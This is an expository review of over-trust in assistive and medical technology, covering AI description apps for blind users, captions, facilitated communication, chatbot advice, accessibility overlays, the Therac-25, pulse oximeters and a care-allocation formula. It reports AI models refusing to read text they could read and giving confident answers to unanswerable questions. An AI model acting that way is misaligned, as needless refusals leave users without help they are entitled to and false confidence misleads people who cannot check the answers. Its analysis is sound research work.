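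This caution is sensible because, in the earlier calculation about ringing a friend, a check was worth more when a wrong answer would do more harm. But as Dey and colleagues point out, the user has to know in advance which questions are risky. For example, a user may think a question about a can of soup is unimportant, even though the soup could contain something they are allergic to.

People find it easiest to check answers about things they already know. One of Dey's participants caught a measurement error because they knew the subject, though the tool gave no warning. Someone who uses an app because they know nothing about an object can't catch errors this way. Interviews also can't establish how often people follow their own rules, as MacLeod's participant showed when she said she would have shared the skateboarder image.

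### Experienced users and unnoticed errors

Most of these studies recruited small groups of people who already used such apps. All 20 diary participants were experienced, and Dey and colleagues chose their 19 from 33 volunteers partly for how often they used AI. Beginners might trust the tools more, because they have seen fewer failures, or less, because people who distrust an app are unlikely to become regular users. Experience doesn't always make people more careful. One diary participant gradually stopped cross-checking answers after the app had seemed accurate many times.

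Small samples also make the error rates uncertain. The diary participants made between 5 and 62 entries each, so the 22.2% error rate depends heavily on what the most active users asked. One man asked 65 of the 626 questions, often about his own clay sculptures. Another group of 20 people who asked more about letters and less about sculptures might have received many more wrong answers.

The diary study can't show how much harm wrong answers cause in ordinary life, because the researchers had told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the AI. Participants also knew that the researchers would see their photographs and questions, which may have affected what they asked.

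Interviews have a different weakness, because people can describe only the errors they noticed. Hong and Kacorri asked their participants about each app they used regularly, which gave 20 combinations of person and app. In nine of these, the person never verified the app's output, and in six, the person reported never encountering an error. Some of those apps may have been very accurate for the tasks involved, but a person who doesn't check has little way of knowing.

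To solve this problem, researchers would have to compare each answer with the photograph, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did, and also ask users how likely they think the answer is to be right. Interviewing more people would not solve it.

### Blaming the photograph

When an app fails, blind users sometimes suspect their own photography. One of Alharbi's participants wondered whether inaccurate answers were due to "my picture taking skills", and one of Sakib's described the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". Sakib and colleagues call this a self-blame bias. They argue that it protects the model from scrutiny, because people who assume they took a bad picture have no reason to think less of the model.

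There is little evidence that blaming the photograph is a bias. Bad photographs do cause many failures, and the participant who mentioned garbage was talking about an app that couldn't identify an object, rather than one that misidentified it. Blaming the photograph can also be useful if it leads someone to take a better one. It is harmful when the photograph is good and the model's description is wrong, because the user may keep adjusting the camera and will go on trusting the model too much.

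Users could tell these cases apart more easily if apps always reported when a photograph was inadequate, because any answer would then mean that the picture was good enough. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested 12 freely available models on whether they could recognize inadequate photographs, among other abilities. They first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments. Of these, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it, and many said they struggled to verify what it told them.

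The researchers then tested the models on photographs and videos that blind people had taken. Accuracy on English questions about the photographs ranged from 40% to 76%. The two best models had trained on material from the same collection, so their scores may be inflated. No model averaged more than 45% when the questions were translated into 34 other languages.

Some questions about the videos could not be answered from the footage. In one example, the user asked what was written on a parcel. The right response was that the video did not show enough to tell, but a model replied "Amazon". Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, said that the hardest questions repeatedly received the most confident answers, even when the material was insufficient (Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*).

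Models also declined to answer questions they could have answered. One model correctly gave the title of a book in a photograph when asked in English, but when asked in Greek about the same photograph, it replied that the question could not be answered. A user who heard this reply might well have retaken the picture, although nothing was wrong with it.

These were fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, but GPT-4o had a similar problem in the diary study. When it declined to read text, it was usually because it treated the content as sensitive. It refused to read the details of one participant's letter but read out another's in full, including his salary. When text was unreadable, it still tried to give a confident-sounding answer. Users could therefore infer little about whether the text was legible from whether GPT-4o answered or refused.

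An app that can report low confidence may still give many wrong labels. Hong and Kacorri's app returned "Don't know" whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold, which happened 216 times. Participants responded sensibly, usually by turning the product to show another side. But about a quarter of the labels the app gave were wrong. A higher threshold would probably have prevented some of these errors but also led to many more requests for another photograph.

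### Errors on clear pictures

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but they still fail some questions about pictures that sighted people can answer easily. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple questions, 58% of which came with an image. One question asked how many coffee mugs in the foreground had no steam rising from them. Another asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

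The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, which is better than a typical sighted person working alone. The four people Kelly and colleagues tested on a sample of 136 of the questions were right 91% of the time. By this measure, a blind person using one of the best models might do as well as someone who asks a sighted friend, at least when the photograph is clear.

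The models scored lower when they had to be right every time. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every variant several times. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant four times. The five best models averaged 86%, and one of the weaker ones scored 19%. Users of an app may not know which model it runs on, or whether the developer chose a fast, cheap one.

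Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols, which makes sense if the model misread the image and then reasoned from the wrong facts. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

These error rates can't be applied directly to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, which made the test harder for models than a random set of simple questions. But they also removed questions with ambiguous pictures, whereas a blind person's photograph may be blurry or leave out half the label.

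When a user asks an app about the same picture twice, two matching answers are weaker confirmation than they seem. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of the groups. The best models did much better, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain groups of questions. A model that makes a mistake about a picture is therefore more likely than usual to make another when the user asks again.

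## Tools for hearing, speech, social understanding and web access

A blind person using a description app usually decides for themselves whether to believe it. With many other assistive tools, someone else decides. An employer might think captions can replace an interpreter, or a website owner might trust an accessibility checker. If the tool is wrong, the disabled person suffers most of the consequences.

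### Errors in automatic captions

Researchers usually measure caption accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. For *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues tested eleven services in June 2023 on three-minute recordings, mostly of university lectures. The average error rate was 7.0% for native English speakers, or about ten errors a minute at the lecturers' typical speed, and 10.2% for people speaking English as a second language. On the native speakers' lectures, the best service averaged 2.9% and the worst 20.1%.

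Live television is harder to caption. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) found an average error rate of 17.2% when a commercial service captioned 70 clips from American broadcasts. The captions originally broadcast, most of them probably made by people, had a higher error rate of 33.8% and often left out whole passages.

An error rate doesn't show how misleading the errors are, because a missing "the" counts as much as a missing "not". Some regulators instead use the NER model, in which trained assessors grade each error. According to *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, a "standard" error confuses viewers or loses information they need, while a "serious" error introduces a new meaning that is believable but wrong. A reader who sees "tick tock" can probably work out that the speaker said "TikTok". But if a pharmacist says "you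 can't take these with alcohol" and the caption reads "can", the reader can't tell from the text that it's wrong.

There is little evidence on how often deaf and hard-of-hearing readers notice such errors. Thompson and colleagues asked 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate the clips. When the automatic captions appeared in time with the speech, participants rated their quality at 5.2 out of 7 and their own understanding at 5.7. But the researchers did not test comprehension, and someone who had confidently misunderstood a clip would also have rated their understanding highly.

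Participants' ratings followed the error rate less closely for automatic captions (a correlation of −0.39) than for broadcast ones (−0.69). The automatic captions varied less in accuracy, which by itself would weaken the correlation to about −0.55, and with only 70 clips, chance could explain the rest. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that errors in automatic captions are harder to spot.

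Readers can check captions against lip movements, the picture and whatever they can hear, but only if the captions arrive in time. The broadcast captions were about eight seconds late on average. One participant said delays made them give up reading and concentrate on what they could hear, "which we know is not reliable".

Caption errors can also affect how hearing people judge a speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 people short talks with the sound on. Viewers rated speakers about 3.9 out of 5 for clear speech and apparent knowledge when the subtitles were accurate, and about 3.5 when roughly three words in ten were wrong. They gave these lower ratings even though they could hear what each speaker had really said. Some may have blamed the program's mistakes on the speaker's pronunciation, and others may have found the subtitles distracting.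 The penalty was about the same for American and Indian accents, but speakers whose speech the software transcribes poorly would face it more often.

### When captions replace an interpreter

A hearing manager can easily check captions by listening while reading, but a deaf employee may have no independent way to check them. The manager doesn't depend on the captions, though, and may notice that most of the words are right without considering what it would be like to follow a meeting from the text alone. Captions also do less than an interpreter, since they don't turn an employee's signing into speech, and written English is a second language for many people who sign.

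Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, describe a broader pattern they call "rushed or forced adoption". An organisation with a legal duty to provide access adopts a cheap tool too early, and the tool undermines support that already worked. Their example is a poor automatic sign language translator that replaces human interpreters, so that the organisation appears to have provided access while deaf people's needs go unmet. They link this to over-trust, because much discussion of assistive technology assumes that adding AI must help.

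Wang and colleagues reviewed 76 publications from 2019 to 2023 and recorded 175 instances of harm. Their review can't show how common rushed adoption is, because they selected publications that discussed harm and counted feared harms as well as actual ones. The interpreter example is a warning about what could happen rather than a documented case.

A current lawsuit may provide a real example. Romero (2026), in *Apple swapped his sign language interpreters for iPads*, reports that a deaf worker is suing Apple over the change, and that his sales were "outstanding" once live interpreters came back. The court has not yet tested his account. An iPad can also connect a worker to a remote human interpreter, so the change doesn't necessarily mean relying on automatic captions.

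A better study would give deaf employees or students the same material with an interpreter and with automatic captions, then test what they understood. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites studies that found automatic captions too inaccurate to give deaf and hard-of-hearing readers full access to speech. But speech recognition has improved quickly, so older comparisons may understate how well current captions work.

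### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person types or points to letters. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen popularised it in the United States from about 1990. Facilitators reported that people whom doctors had considered severely intellectually disabled were suddenly writing fluent sentences. The method is the best-studied case of people mistaking the source of words produced through a communication aid, although it involves no AI.

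In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators in New York State. The typist and facilitator each looked at a picture that the other could not see, and the typist then named the picture with the facilitator's support. Sometimes the two pictures were the same and sometimes they were different. In other trials the facilitator saw no picture. The results followed this pattern:

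| Typist sees | Facilitator sees | Typed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Often "key" |
| Key | Cup | Sometimes "cup", never "key" |
| Key | Nothing | Never "key" |

The typists never correctly named a picture that only they had seen. When the typist and facilitator saw different pictures, any correct name was for the facilitator's picture, so the facilitators must have been producing the answers. Other controlled tests had similar results, and a 2014 systematic review by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues concluded that the messages came from the facilitators.

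Most facilitators were sincere. People can make small movements without realising it, as users of a Ouija board do. In experiments published in 2003, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to answer questions by sensing the finger movements of another person, who in fact could not hear the questions. The students answered easy questions correctly far more often than expected by chance, yet gave the other person much of the credit. A facilitator's sincere impression that a hand is moving towards a letter may therefore be worthless as evidence that the typist is choosing it.

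Believers discounted the tests, arguing that testing made typists anxious, that it insulted them by questioning their ability, and that some autistic people have trouble finding the right word on demand. These are reasonable concerns about testing disabled people, and they might explain a blank or a random wrong word, but they don't explain why a typist would name a picture that only the facilitator had seen. The same typists also answered correctly under the same conditions when the facilitator had seen the picture they were shown.

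Supporters could also point to a 1996 study by Donald Cardinal and colleagues, in which some typists gave correct answers after weeks of practice, although critics faulted its controls. But personal experience probably persuaded believers more than any study. A parent who had apparently just read a child's first "I love you" had a strong reason to reject a test indicating that the words were someone else's. Some facilitators changed their minds, including Janyce Boynton, who stopped using the method after failing a picture test and later campaigned against it.

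These results don't apply to everyone who types to communicate. Many people with little or no speech use a keyboard, switch or eye tracker without anyone touching them or holding the device. A listener who doubts their words because of facilitated communication makes the opposite mistake.

### Messages suggested by AI

Some communication aids use language models to suggest what a person might want to say. Someone who selects letters by looking at them may manage only a few words a minute, so a good suggestion can save much effort. In 2024, Shanqing Cai and colleagues described SpeakFaster, which lets a user enter little more than the first letter of each word. A language model then proposes complete phrases based on these letters and the conversation so far. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, entered text 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with their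 usual methods. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites similar work in which these aids greatly reduced the physical and mental effort of communicating.

Unlike a typist in facilitated communication, the user of such an aid can choose or reject a suggestion independently. But for someone who types ten words a minute, writing a 15-word reply exactly takes a minute and a half, while choosing a suggestion that is roughly right might take five seconds. The user may sensibly accept the suggestion, even if it is more cheerful than they feel or leaves out a reservation. The listener hears a fluent sentence and cannot tell how closely it matches what the user wanted to say.

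Users are aware of this problem. When Stephanie Valencia and colleagues tried AI suggestions with 12 users of communication aids in 2023, participants valued the saved effort but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. Researchers know much less about whether listeners attribute the suggested phrases to the user or to the AI. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people did barely better than chance at telling whether a person or a language model had written a short self-description. This suggests that listeners would often miss the AI's contribution, but the experiment did not test conversations with disabled people who use communication aids.

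Researchers could adapt the picture test to measure the AI's influence. They could ask a user to describe a picture while giving the language model misleading information about it, then count how often the final message matched the misleading information instead of the picture. They would also need to ask listeners how much of the message they attributed to the user. Listeners who know that an aid contains AI might give its user too little credit, which would seriously harm someone who already struggles to be heard.

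### Advice for autistic workers

Some autistic people use chatbots to interpret social situations and decide how to respond. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified as autistic. The posters used ChatGPT to help them plan, manage emotions and translate between autistic and non-autistic styles of communication. Posts like these don't show how often a chatbot's advice is good.

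In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), eleven autistic people asked for advice about problems they had faced at work, in short text conversations with GPT-4 and with a graduate student posing as a second chatbot. Nine preferred GPT-4. On average, participants rated its helpfulness at 5.8 out of 7 and the student's at 4.2. For the last five participants, the researchers matched the speed and length of GPT-4's replies to the student's, and GPT-4's ratings were still higher.

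Participants most often praised the layout of GPT-4's answers, which broke problems into lists and steps. Many also liked its speed and privacy, and some liked its polite, earnest tone. The student often asked follow-up questions, which several participants found tiresome. GPT-4 tended instead to answer at once, filling in missing details with assumptions that worried four participants.

A job coach who specialised in supporting neurodivergent people then reviewed the conversations. She thought much of GPT-4's advice matched her own, and called one answer "great, actually, perfect". But she also found serious faults. GPT-4 advised people to "be approachable" without explaining how, although non-autistic people often take that to include eye contact, which many autistic people find difficult. It encouraged one person to embrace their unique qualities, which the coach thought could cause trouble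 in an unsympathetic workplace. Its advice also tended not to cover conversations that went badly, leaving people unprepared if, for example, a supervisor refused a request.

The participants' preference is weak evidence of over-trust. Nobody measured what happened when people followed the advice, and the coach was only one expert, with her own view of how far autistic people should adapt to an employer. The human adviser was a student with three years' work experience, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would prefer GPT-4 to a professional coach. Five of the 11 participants said they had no one to ask for help with communication at work. The participant quoted in the paper's title said a chatbot was "the only thing I can trust" because not every company is inclusive. She was comparing it with her workplace, and may have meant safety from judgement more than accuracy.

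Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. Jang and colleagues found that even then, its advice tended to assume a non-autistic user, though less than before. Later work suggests that disclosure can create a different problem. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six language models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go on a date. When the user mentioned autism, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance.

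The 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this advice. Some found it supportive because it allowed for the possibility that a social event might be exhausting. Others found it infantilising and worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. Someone who receives only one answer can't tell how much disclosing their autism changed it. They could easily ask again in a new conversation without mentioning autism, but they would still have to decide which answer suited them better. The six models were fairly small or old, so current chatbots may respond differently.

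*NeuroBridge* (2025) criticises tools that teach autistic people to conform, and instead uses AI to help non-autistic people understand autistic communication. This divides the work of adapting more fairly, but it also shifts the risk of deference to non-autistic people, who could believe the AI's account of what an autistic colleague means without asking that colleague.

### Accessibility checkers and accessiBe

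Blind people often use the web through a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud. It relies on code that the website's owner may never see, such as written descriptions of images and labels for form boxes. Automated checkers scan this code for breaches of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard.

An automated accessibility checker can reliably detect that an image has no description, that a form field has no label, or that text is too pale against its background. It is much less reliable at judging meaning. A photograph of a wheelchair ramp with the description "image 27" may pass because a description exists. A checker also can't easily determine whether instructions make sense when read aloud, or whether someone using only a keyboard could finish buying a ticket.

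In 2017, the UK's Government Digital Service built a web page with more than 140 deliberate barriers and ran a set of automated checkers on it. The best checker found about 40% of the barriers, and all the checkers together missed more than a quarter. Deque, a company that sells accessibility software, reported in 2021 that automated tests found 57% of the problems in its clients' audits. The figures differ partly because Deque counted every occurrence of a problem, and the faults that software detects easily, such as pale text, tend to occur many times on the same site.

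A checker's warnings therefore deserve more deference than a lack of warnings. In 2019, the web developer Manuel Matuzović made this point by building a page that was almost impossible for anyone to use but scored a perfect 100 for accessibility in Google's Lighthouse checker. A site owner who saw only the score could easily make an omission error.

Some companies sell "overlays", programs that try to repair a page automatically as it loads. accessiBe advertised that its AI-powered overlay, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that this claim was false or unsupported, and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million in a settlement, without a court ruling on the allegations. The final order, approved that April, bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated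 products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence.

Specialists already had a low opinion of overlays. In a 2021 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, 67% of people who worked on web accessibility rated them not very effective or not effective at all, as did 72% of respondents with disabilities. The respondents were not a random sample of web users, and some earned their living by fixing websites manually, but many had direct experience of how overlays performed.

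The settlement doesn't show how many website owners believed accessiBe's claims. Some may have doubted them but bought the overlay anyway, as a cheap way to look compliant or discourage lawsuits. Others probably didn't know anything was wrong, because a sighted person using a mouse could visit the site every day without encountering the barriers. An owner who dismissed a blind customer's complaint because the software reported full compliance would show automation bias in the strict sense. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to compare customers' complaints with the software's reports and the owners' responses.

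## Cases in which the device was believed over the person

A website owner who believes accessibility software over a blind customer rarely leaves a record. But when a machine injures a patient or a program cuts someone's care, investigators, doctors and courts sometimes write down what the device reported, what the person said and why the staff believed the device. These records can't show how often staff believe a device over a person, because almost nobody writes up a case in which a clinician trusted a device that was right.

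Cases in which a device was believed over a person do not always involve over-trust. Staff may doubt an output but follow it because their employer requires them to. An institution may have no firm view of a program's accuracy but keep using it because it saves money or settles arguments. The patient may not be able to tell these cases from over-trust, so researchers need evidence of what the staff believed and what happened to those who disagreed.

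### Burns from the Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* from government memos, letters and court testimony, much of it not public.

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. Equipment on a rotating turntable converted this beam to X-rays and weakened it before it reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits that blocked the beam if the settings were unsafe. AECL relied mostly on software for this protection in the Therac-25.

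At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss part of a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed 6 of 202 units delivered when the patient had received far too much.

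| Accident | What the machine or its maker indicated | What the patient reported or showed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | AECL told the hospital physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible | "You burned me", and later a burn through to her back | A technician told her it was not possible, and her treatment continued |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose" | A burning, tingling shock in the hip | The operator had restarted the beam four times before she could report it |
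| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the damage | Striped reddening on her hip | Staff recorded "cause unknown" |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54" and too low a dose | Heat and shocks, after which he pounded on the door | A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the machine treated other patients that day |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" again | "Fire" on the side of his face | The physicist took the machine out of service |

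(The sixth accident, at Yakima in January 1987, involved a different software fault.)

The operators had reasons for trusting the machine. One testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Error messages were also common and nearly always harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. When the Tyler operator restarted the beam in March, she hadn't heard her patient, because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. She trusted the machine too much, but unlike the technician in Marietta, she was not discounting a patient's account.

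The Yakima staff investigated the injury and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her hip. They ruled out an overdose largely because AECL had told them that a recent modification made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. AECL's letter also said that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although the company had known about the Hamilton patient for months and the Marietta patient had already sued it. The hospital's deference was more reasonable than AECL's confidence, because AECL had access to much stronger evidence of a fault. The hospital knew of one puzzling burn, while AECL could have known of three in seven months, from a model of which only 11 were ever installed.

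It is harder to say whether AECL believed its own assurances. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and, without justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, which suggests sincere overconfidence. But Leveson and Turner also report the Tyler physicist's claim that AECL staff told him they knew of no overdoses, which the company had an obvious interest in saying. AECL may have been both overconfident and protecting its interests.

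The physicist, Fritz Hager, eventually reproduced the fault with the operator. AECL's engineer could not do so until Hager explained that the data had to be edited quickly. Both Tyler patients died of their injuries. The first had been prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. The exact doses remain uncertain. The cause of the Hamilton accident is also uncertain. AECL attributed it to a faulty switch, but Leveson and Turner think it was probably a software error. In 1987 AECL recalled the machines and added hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner point out that until then, patients' reactions had been the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

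### Oxygen readings and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light passing through it. Skin pigment absorbs some of this light, and the devices tend to give higher readings for people with darker skin. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. Among patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, the true figure was below 88% for 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

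Tomisa Starr, a Black patient, told NBC News that a hospital refused her extra oxygen because her reading was normal. When she told the staff about the research, one replied, "Who told you that?" Her account shows how a clinician might dismiss both a patient's symptoms and a sound argument. Only an arterial blood test, however, could show whether her reading was wrong.

Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Noha Aboelata, a doctor, was trying to get home oxygen for a Black man, but Medicare would pay for it only if his oxygen level was below 90%, and his oximeter reading was too high. She thought the reading looked too good for someone in his condition and sent him for a blood test, which showed that he qualified. If she hadn't doubted the reading, the payment rule would have denied him oxygen. Other patients told her that ambulance crews had left them at home because their readings were "fine".

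The best measurements come from Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to people with COVID-19 at home. In 24 intensive care units, they compared 11,018 readings from 903 patients with arterial blood tests, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

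Such a small difference can matter a lot near a threshold. Suppose a group of patients have dangerously low oxygen, and their readings average 93% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the guidance is to seek help at 94% or below, about 31% of the readings will be falsely reassuring. If every reading were 1.5 points higher, about 60% would be. Martin and colleagues found differences of this size. With the worst model, patients whose true level was 92% or lower had readings above 94% about 62% of the time if they had dark skin and 27% if they had light skin. False alarms were less common with darker skin.

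The patients in that study were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can increase the bias, so the error may be smaller for people at home. The readings also played no part in treatment, so the study measured how inaccurate they were but not how they affected anyone's decisions.

*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used the records of American patients with COVID-19 to study the consequences of falsely high readings. Among 8,635 patients who didn't obviously need treatment on arrival, Black patients had 46% higher odds than white patients of a reading too high to show that they needed it. Patients with such readings received treatment after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose oximeters correctly showed low oxygen. Their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days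 were 2.4 times as high, regardless of race. Deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups.

A median delay of 48 minutes seems too short to explain that many extra readmissions. Falsely high readings may also have led doctors to send patients home too early, or the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the analysis included only patients who had an arterial blood test, which could reveal the error. It left out patients whose doctors believed the oximeter and never ordered the test, and those patients may have fared worse.

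This also helps explain why the problem rarely appears in incident files. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* quotes the UK regulator as "not aware of any incidents" in which an oximeter had caused harm because of a patient's skin colour. But staff can't report an error they haven't discovered, and even after a bad outcome, it is hard to tell how much one reading contributed.

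Sleep clinics often count an interruption in breathing only if a pulse oximeter records a large enough drop in the patient's oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method identified about 20% fewer of the interruptions seen in airflow measurements among Black participants than among white ones. The airflow sensor had detected the missed interruptions, but the scoring rule excluded them because of the oximeter reading.

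The international standard for oximeters requires tests on only ten people and sets no requirements for skin tone. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed testing at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues warn that the proposal would still allow a 1.5-point difference between light and dark skin, about as large as the worst they found. The proposal is still a draft, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA's public advice page, *Pulse Oximeters*, tells people at home not to rely only on the device and to track their symptoms.

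Aboelata's clinic, Roots Community Health, has sued companies that make or sell oximeters. MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic and three distributors settled, while Masimo, GE Healthcare and two pharmacy chains remained defendants. A patient who doubts a reading can ask for an arterial blood test, but a clinician has to agree to order it.

### Navigation during sinus surgery

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its distributor, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the system now included AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, describes injuries reported after that change. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after injuries to a major artery. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny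 after injury reports* says that at least ten patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and that most of the reports alleged that TruDi had shown instruments in the wrong place.

Malfunction reports rose from eight in the three years before AI was added to about 100 afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware. If the later reports cover four years, the annual rate was about nine times as high. The AI didn't necessarily make each operation riskier, because more hospitals may have used the system, and publicity and lawsuits may have prompted more reports.

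Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, and one suit claims that TruDi was arguably safer before AI was added. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no evidence linked the AI to any injury. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) says that Acclarent denied the claims and said it did not design or manufacture the system. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and FDA device reports are not meant to establish causes.

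Even if TruDi did show the wrong position, the surgeons may not have trusted it over better evidence. A surgeon can usually see part of the area through a camera and knows where the arteries should be. To identify automation bias, investigators would need to know what the camera showed when TruDi's display was wrong, and whether the surgeon noticed a conflict. If nothing looked wrong, the surgeon's situation was much like that of the operator at Tyler.

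### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate. For three months he had been replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

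The man had read about the harms of salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He had studied nutrition at college and saw this as a personal experiment. He said he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer probably concerned another purpose, such as cleaning.

The doctors who reported the man's bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what he asked, what warnings he received or whether he ignored them. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't show that ChatGPT told him to eat bromide. When asked about the case, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pointed to its service terms, according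 to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

A single case report can establish that something is possible. The blood test shows beyond reasonable doubt that the man had bromide poisoning, and his account gives a believable explanation of how it happened. The report can't show how many people receive similar advice, how many follow it, or whether this man would have tried bromide anyway. He already had a theory, and ChatGPT may have supplied only the idea of using bromide. Doctors are also much more likely to publish a case of unusual poisoning than one in which a chatbot's advice prevented a poisoning.

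The same report also gives a good example of doctors overriding a device. The hospital's analyser indicated that the man had too much chloride in his blood, although he had avoided chloride for three months. This type of analyser can register bromide as chloride. His doctors noticed that his other results didn't fit a true excess of chloride, consulted poison specialists and concluded that bromide was the most likely explanation. Like the observer who knows about the broken leg, they had a specific reason to distrust the number.

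### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people with low incomes, gave her 56 hours of help a week at home. In 2016 a state assessor asked her a long list of questions and entered the answers into a computer, which allotted her 32 hours. Dobbs protested that her condition hadn't changed and that 32 hours was not enough. She later told The Verge that neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand what had happened.

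Arkansas had previously let nurses use their judgement to set the hours of care. The new program sorted people into groups by their answers, and each group had a fixed number of hours. The groups came from data on how much care similar people had used, so the program shared out hours without measuring what Dobbs needed.

The state argued that nurses had given different numbers of hours to people with similar needs, and that a formula would be more objective. Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas support this argument in general, but a formula also repeats its mistakes. The litigation exposed an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which had affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. A vendor had also used a version that left out problems related to diabetes.

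The assessors weren't allowed to change the result, so their compliance is not evidence that they believed it. Over-trust better explains the behavior of the agency, which apparently didn't notice the errors until people sued. But an agency that wanted to control spending, or to end arguments with nurses about hours, would also have had little reason to look for errors. The court records don't show which mattered more.

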